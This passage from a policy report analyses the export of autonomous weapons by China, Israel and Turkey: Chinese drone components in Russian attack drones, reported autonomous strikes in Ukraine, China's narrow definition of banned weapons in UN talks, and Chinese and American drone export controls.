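The ASN-301 is China's closest equivalent to the Harpy. It looks like the Harpy, and if it also works like one, it selects which radar to attack, though the resemblance is stronger evidence about its airframe than about its software. A Chinese company has displayed the ASN-301 to foreign buyers, but no foreign government has publicly confirmed buying it.

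CASC also markets the CH-901, a small munition that soldiers launch from a tube. Like the American Switchblade, it carries a camera and sends video to an operator, but a video link doesn't necessarily mean that the operator chooses the target.

Bode and Watts's catalog includes Chinese munitions, but they found references to AI for only two weapons, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3. This is modest evidence that China was not leading the export of AI-guided munitions in 2023. It is weaker evidence about autonomy in general, because the Harpy selects targets without AI and Chinese companies may publish less about their products.

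### Chinese parts in other countries' weapons

China could spread weapon autonomy without exporting finished weapons. Its companies sell drones, motors, cameras, autopilots and small computers worldwide, and both sides in the war in Ukraine build weapons from them.

Most of these parts do not help a weapon choose a target. Even tracking software, which lets a consumer drone from the Chinese company DJI follow a cyclist, only tracks what a person has marked. A small drone needs the same additions as a Wing Loong to select targets: recognition software, a computer to run it and permission to fire.

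Russia's V2U attack drone appears to have all of these. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that it could search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Most of its parts were Chinese, including the engine, the rangefinder and a Leetop minicomputer, but the minicomputer's processor was a Jetson Orin, made by the American company Nvidia. A pilot could also fly the drone through its mobile-phone modem, so a person could still have chosen the target.

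Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that V2U drones recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link, and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. The missing modem does not prove this, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. The software is better evidence, because the V2U reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a freely available program that recognizes objects in images.

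Leetop's board connects the Nvidia processor, which runs the recognition program, to the rest of the drone. Someone had to train that program on images of targets and connect its output to the controls. Russian developers are the most likely candidates, and the published accounts name no Chinese company as the developer of the targeting software.

Bondar's wider count also suggests that China is not the main source of computing hardware. She examined 705 parts that could support AI, all from Russian drones. American companies had made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors, while Chinese companies had made less than 9 percent of the total. Her count assigns each part to the country where its manufacturer has its headquarters and doesn't show how the part reached Russia. She writes that since 2022 restricted Western chips have reached Russia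 mainly through China. Some processors in the count may also not have been used for AI in the drones where investigators found them.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) gave a much higher estimate, saying that Chinese firms allegedly supply 60 percent of the critical parts in Russia's drones. Both figures could be right, because critical parts include engines and batteries, which Bondar left out. Russia may need Chinese parts to build as many drones as it does, while relying on China much less for the drones' ability to choose targets.

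### What drones in Ukraine decide

In most attacks that use machine vision, a person still selects the target. Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, locks onto an object its operator has chosen and keeps steering toward it if jamming cuts the radio link. The basic version follows contrast and movement and can't tell a tank from a tractor, according to Bondar. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, so such tracking is already common. Russia's Tyuvik drones also home in on targets that operators have chosen, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

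Russia has also tried making the Molniya more autonomous. On July 6, 2026, a drone attack on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians. The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Ukrainian investigators found Jetson Orin computers and cameras in the wreckage of the drones used in the attack, but no antennas for contacting an operator. They said the code from the drone that killed the civilians showed which kinds of targets it had been trained to recognize. The Times's reporters saw two other drones from the attack, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians.

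The Insider reported that the drone had been trained to recognize propane tanks but failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached them. Ukrainian experts believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, such as a particular gas station, where it picks its final target. If the operator had already decided to attack that gas station, the drone may only have been choosing where to hit it, but if the operator sent it to look for any propane tank in the area, the drone was selecting the target.

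Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. Around mid-2024, ten drones reportedly cut their radio links near Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without human approval. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, made the claim, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The drones had instructions to destroy anything in a given area, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). If Kokhanovskyy is right, they were autonomous weapons by almost any definition.

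Ukrainian companies are writing much of their own targeting software. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that they are developing standalone programs that recognize targets and steer the last stretch of an attack, which manufacturers can add to many kinds of drone. A drone built largely from Chinese parts can therefore become autonomous after the parts leave China, without help from the companies that made them.

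### The three exporters compared

On the public evidence, Israel has exported more weapon autonomy than China. Turkey may have too, but that depends largely on what the Kargu-2's software did in Libya. A confirmed foreign sale of the ASN-301, with proof that it finds and attacks radars as the Harpy does, would change China's position more than many more Wing Loong sales would.

| Exporter | Number of buyers | Type of autonomy | Strength of evidence |
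|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | At least five for the Harpy | Selects radars to attack | Strong for the design, weak for autonomous use in combat |
| Turkey | 32 for armed drones since 2021, mostly remotely controlled | The Kargu-2 may select targets by camera | Disputed: UN investigators called it autonomous and STM denied it |
| China | About 15 for armed drones, none confirmed for the ASN-301 | The ASN-301 probably selects radars; exported parts can support other countries' targeting software | Weak for finished autonomous weapons, good for parts |

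## How have Chinese and American export rules affected the spread?

China asks other governments to ban autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover nothing China is known to export. Its export licenses, like America's, depend mostly on a drone's size, range, engine and buyer. Neither country has published a drone-export threshold that depends on whether a person or the drone selects the target.

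### The weapon China wants to ban

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members can add protocols against particular weapons. Members decide by consensus, so any member can block a text. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, written for the convention's 2016 review conference, China backed a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. It warned that these weapons would make wars easier to start and could not reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians.

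In April 2018 China said which weapons it had in mind. Its new paper listed five characteristics:

1. Lethality, meaning a payload big enough to kill.
2. Autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target.
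5. Evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Hardly any real weapon has all five.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control during the task | Impossible to stop | Indiscriminate | Learns by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Loong II flown by a crew | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Harpy searching for radars | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | No |
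| Gun drone that shoots any human shape in a set area | Yes | Yes | Only without a radio link | Arguably | No |
| Buried anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |

Even a land mine, which kills whoever steps on it, falls outside the ban because it doesn't learn. China's ASN-301 would meet the same criteria as the Harpy if it works the same way. The Blowfish would fall outside the ban even if all of Ziyan's advertising claims were true, and a manufacturer could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch.

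In his CNAS report, Gregory Allen called the definition "bizarrely narrow" and the resulting ban unnecessary and useless. He thought China had won good publicity without giving up any weapon it was developing. In *"AI weapons" in Chinese military innovation*, Kania (2020) pointed out that no military seems to want a weapon it cannot switch off, and that a weapon with indiscriminate effects would violate the laws of war anyway. She suspected China of "legal warfare", which means using international law to constrain rivals while avoiding constraints on itself.

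More charitable readings are possible. Allen did not conclude that Chinese officials were insincere about arms races, since governments have often lamented such races while taking part in them. Several officials had told him privately that they feared AI would make it easier to start a war or escalate one by mistake. One military scholar favored something like arms control but doubted that anyone could monitor it. A diplomat who shared that view might reasonably start with the most extreme weapon, on which agreement is easiest.

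China's chosen model, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, also deserves more attention than its critics give it, because it covers exports. The protocol prohibits using blinding lasers or transferring them to anyone, but not developing or producing them. In 2018, China's delegation told campaigners that it likewise supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production, according to Stop Killer Robots (2018). A faithful copy of the protocol would therefore ban exports of these weapons, which is more than most proposals for "human control" would do directly. The precedent is also awkward for China. The Chinese arms maker NORINCO was offering a blinding laser for sale in 1995, so the protocol made China give up a real product, whereas a ban on weapons with all five characteristics would not.

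### From "acceptable" weapons to the 2026 talks

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) made the five characteristics the criteria for "unacceptable" weapons and proposed that states prohibit them. "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous, as long as people always controlled them and could suspend them at any time. Each country would regulate acceptable weapons according to its own circumstances.

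The prohibition applies only to weapons with all five characteristics, and Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, also described them as a package. This leaves many weapons in neither category, including most of the ones people argue about. For example, a Harpy that nobody can recall is not acceptable, because no one can suspend it, but it is not unacceptable either, because it attacks only certain radars and does not learn. The paper helpfully separates autonomy in the "killing chain" from autonomy in systems such as reconnaissance drones, but it does not mention exports.

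China has been cautious in UN votes on autonomous weapons. It abstained in 2023 when the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed its first resolution on them, Computer Weekly reported. Israel and Turkey, the two rival exporters, also abstained, as did Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two of China's largest drone customers. China abstained again in December 2025 on a resolution that 164 countries supported. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, called the weapons convention the best forum and said its expert group should continue discussions. It also deplored the "irresponsible transfer of conventional weapons", but did not apply the phrase to drones or to China.

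In 2026 the United States and Russia did more visible damage to the UN talks on autonomous weapons than China did. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text defining these weapons. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed on the last day, including a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. China's state news agency, which published the second report, has an obvious interest in the story but was relaying the Washington Post.

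On October 29, 163 countries voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, the five that voted no were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China voted yes, abstained or did not vote.

The convention's review conference in November then failed to open treaty negotiations. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", so the delegates settled on a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force is undecided. They aim to finish by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) does not list China among the blockers. This is weak evidence of Chinese support, since much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors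 and a government that opposes a treaty can stay quiet while others block it.

So no treaty specifically restricts exports of autonomous weapons, and the job falls to national licensing.

### How China licenses drones

Chinese law treats a Wing Loong as a military product. Only government-authorized arms traders may export one, and they need approval for the deal and a license for the shipment. Regulations from 1997 set three principles: an export should help the buyer defend itself, not harm regional or world peace, and not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. The third gives officials little reason to refuse a government that wants drones to fight its own rebels. China doesn't publish its refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how often the principles stop a sale.

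China regulates civilian drones and parts under separate rules for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. From September 2023 the Commerce Ministry required licenses for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, radars, lasers and radio equipment, and put temporary controls on some consumer drones. A year later it lifted the temporary controls, revised the equipment list, and barred exporters from selling any unlisted civilian drone for military purposes.

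Some of this equipment helps a drone find targets, but the ministry defined it by sensor performance. The lasers it restricted are those that mark targets, so the restriction hampers remotely controlled attacks at least as much as autonomous ones.

The ministry announced its latest revision, which took effect on November 18, on October 19, 2026. The table combines the details in Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026) and Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026).

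| Item | When the controls apply |
|---|---|
| Drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight | Endurance of three hours or more |
| Drones of the same kind with less endurance | 30 minutes to under three hours, if they can take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h |
| Spraying drones | Tanks over 80 liters |
| Autopilots | Special design for drones |
| Engines for controlled drones | Continuous power above 16 kW, turbojet thrust of at least 400 newtons, or piston engines designed to work above 15,420 m |
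| Radio equipment for controlled drones | Among other cases, one ground station can control more than ten aircraft |
| Brushless electric motors | Among other conditions, at least 48 volts, 3 kW and 3 kW per kilogram |

The rule in the second row is a relaxation, because exporters of those drones can get a certificate by filing information before each shipment, which is simpler than full licensing. Militarnyi presents this rule as a new restriction, but Chen, writing in the state-run Global Times, describes it as a way to spare exporters of farm and inspection drones unnecessary paperwork. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of supplier states that China has not joined, sets its corresponding threshold at one hour, so China's three-hour threshold is fairly generous.

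The published summary of the rules mentions autonomy only for spraying drones, in the phrase "autonomous flight control and navigation". Similar wording appears in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement through which 35 supplier states try to keep sprayers that could spread chemical or biological agents from those who would misuse them. This wording covers how a drone flies, including steering by autopilot, but not what it attacks.

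Under these thresholds, a mapping drone that can fly for four hours needs a license even though it cannot recognize anything. A small quadcopter with software trained to recognize soldiers falls below the endurance thresholds if it can fly for only 20 minutes. The 2024 ban on military sales could still block its export, but only if the exporter or a customs officer knows that the buyer intends to put it to military use.

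### Enforcement

Most of the evidence on enforcement concerns parts, and most of it suggests that China enforces its rules poorly. In July 2025 Reuters reported that a Russian arms maker was receiving Chinese engines for Russia's Garpiya attack drone in shipments labeled as industrial cooling units. The engines produce about 37 kilowatts, more than twice the licensing threshold. The mislabeling suggests that someone was worried about the rules, but it also shows how easily a shipper can evade them.

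Enforcement may also be selective. President Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped selling DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine while Russia could still buy them. Beijing denied this. Zelensky had an interest in making the claim, but the Chinese parts in Russian drones make it plausible. Militarnyi expects that under the 2026 revision, Russia could get Chinese government approval for its parts, while Ukraine would face delays, inspections and higher costs. Some Chinese products already reach Ukraine through intermediaries in Poland and the Czech Republic.

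The new rules give customs officers better tools for checking exports. Exporters must declare the technical specifications, the intended use and the end user, and officers can hold a shipment if they doubt the declaration. The rules are less than three weeks old, so it is too early to know how officers will use these powers.

### Why Washington refused to sell

Seven governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest category, Category I, covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometers. Members promise to apply a "strong presumption" of denial to such exports, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and nobody can punish it for a sale.

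The regime treats a large drone like a cruise missile because neither has a pilot on board. An American Reaper can carry about 1,700 kilograms, so it falls in Category I. A crew flies it remotely and chooses its targets, but this does not affect its classification.

China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it. Two of its export drones nevertheless have payloads suspiciously close to the regime's 500-kilogram limit. AVIC's Wing Loong II carries 480 kilograms and CASC's CH-9 carries 490. Those may simply be convenient sizes, and a strict reading could put both aircraft over the limit, because members also count the payload a drone could carry with less fuel. Turkey, which is a member, sells the Bayraktar TB2, which carries about 150 kilograms.

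The MTCR's presumption of denial hindered Reaper sales, but it did not stop the United States from selling smaller armed drones. American governments refused to sell those for other reasons, including worries about human rights, Israel's military advantage and the precedent that armed drones would set. This weakens the common claim that the MTCR gave the market to China.

### Washington loosens its rules

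President Obama's 2015 policy allowed exports of armed drones, but only through government-to-government sales and with assurances about how the buyer would use them. In April 2018, the Trump administration loosened the policy by letting manufacturers sell armed drones directly to foreign governments and ending the special treatment of unarmed drones with laser designators. The State Department listed five aims in its fact sheet: increase trade, strengthen partners, build closer relationships, preserve American military advantage, and prevent the spread of delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction.

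On July 24, 2020, the White House announced that it would treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometers per hour as less restricted Category II drones. The Reaper flies well below that speed, while most cruise missiles exceed it. The United States had proposed a speed rule to its MTCR partners, but they did not agree, so it reinterpreted the guidelines alone. Officials could now consider each request without a presumption of denial, though approval was not guaranteed.

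Trump's second administration loosened American export rules further. In April 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling officials to reconsider the Missile Technology Control Regime's restrictions on Category I exports, and in June he signed another to promote exports of American drones. In September the State Department announced that it would review large drones more like crewed military aircraft than like missiles. Reuters reported that Saudi Arabia had asked for more than 100 Reapers.

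Chinese competition was central to the argument for these changes. When the 2018 policy came out, White House adviser Peter Navarro complained of Chinese copies of American drones on Middle Eastern runways. In 2020 the White House argued that outdated standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the MTCR, hurt American industry and left allies with inferior equipment. Supporters added that a US refusal doesn't stop a country from getting armed drones if China will sell them. An American sale at least comes with conditions, inspections, training and a supply of spare parts that Washington can cut off.

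### Did buyers come back?

Some of China's customers evidently would have preferred an American drone, which supports part of the argument. Jordan bought CH-4s from China after the United States refused to sell it drones, then put them up for sale in 2019 after only a few years. Iraq has also had trouble keeping its CH-4s flying.

But easier American rules brought few buyers back. By CNAS's count, American sales stayed far behind Chinese and Turkish ones through September 2023. The Emirates, which had turned to China after an American refusal, agreed in principle to buy up to 18 armed MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, along with F-35 fighters. American oversight, which was supposed to be a benefit of such sales, helped to stop this one. In December 2021 the Emirates suspended talks on the package, citing American restrictions on how they could operate the equipment, as well as technical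 requirements and cost.

Saudi Arabia also kept buying from China, including the Wing Loong-10B. Its case is a less fair test, because President Biden had restricted offensive arms sales to the kingdom for reasons unrelated to the MTCR. If the Saudis now receive their Reapers and stop ordering Wing Loongs, the case for the 2025 change will look much stronger.

Supporters of the American changes have the most trouble explaining Turkey's success. Turkey overtook China in armed drone exports while belonging to the MTCR, because its TB2 was small enough to avoid the regime's strictest limits. A country that wanted a TB2 had little reason to wait for a Reaper at several times the price, however much Washington relaxed its rules.

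American influence over buyers is also easy to overstate. The American bombs that Saudi Arabia used in Yemen came with conditions, yet one hit a school bus in August 2018 and killed about 40 boys. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon and the State Department had not fully determined how far American arms had contributed to civilian harm there. China exercises even less oversight, so an American sale may be the less bad outcome, but only if it replaces a Chinese one.

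Arms-control advocates also objected to the precedent set by the 2020 decision. The MTCR has no court to enforce its guidelines, so it depends on members expecting each other to follow them. If the United States can reclassify the drones it wants to sell, Russia, also a member, can do the same with a missile. The speed limit of 800 kilometers per hour reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, because a slow one-way attack drone can also carry a large warhead. Supporters of the decision reply that restraint by members achieves little while China sells freely outside the regime. They are probably right about medium-sized armed drones, which had already spread widely by 2020, but the objection is much stronger for large missiles, because far fewer countries can supply them.

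Autonomy had almost no part in the official case for the policy changes. The administrations argued from market share, alliances and deterrence. The 2018 policy came out a year and a half before Esper warned about fully autonomous Chinese drones, and the 2020 announcement, eight months after his speech, set a new threshold based on airspeed rather than autonomy. The US Munitions List, which names the items that need a military export license, covers flight-control systems that let drones swarm, including those that let armed drones coordinate their targeting. That is the closest American export rules come to addressing autonomous weapons, though a human operator could still choose every target such a swarm attacks.
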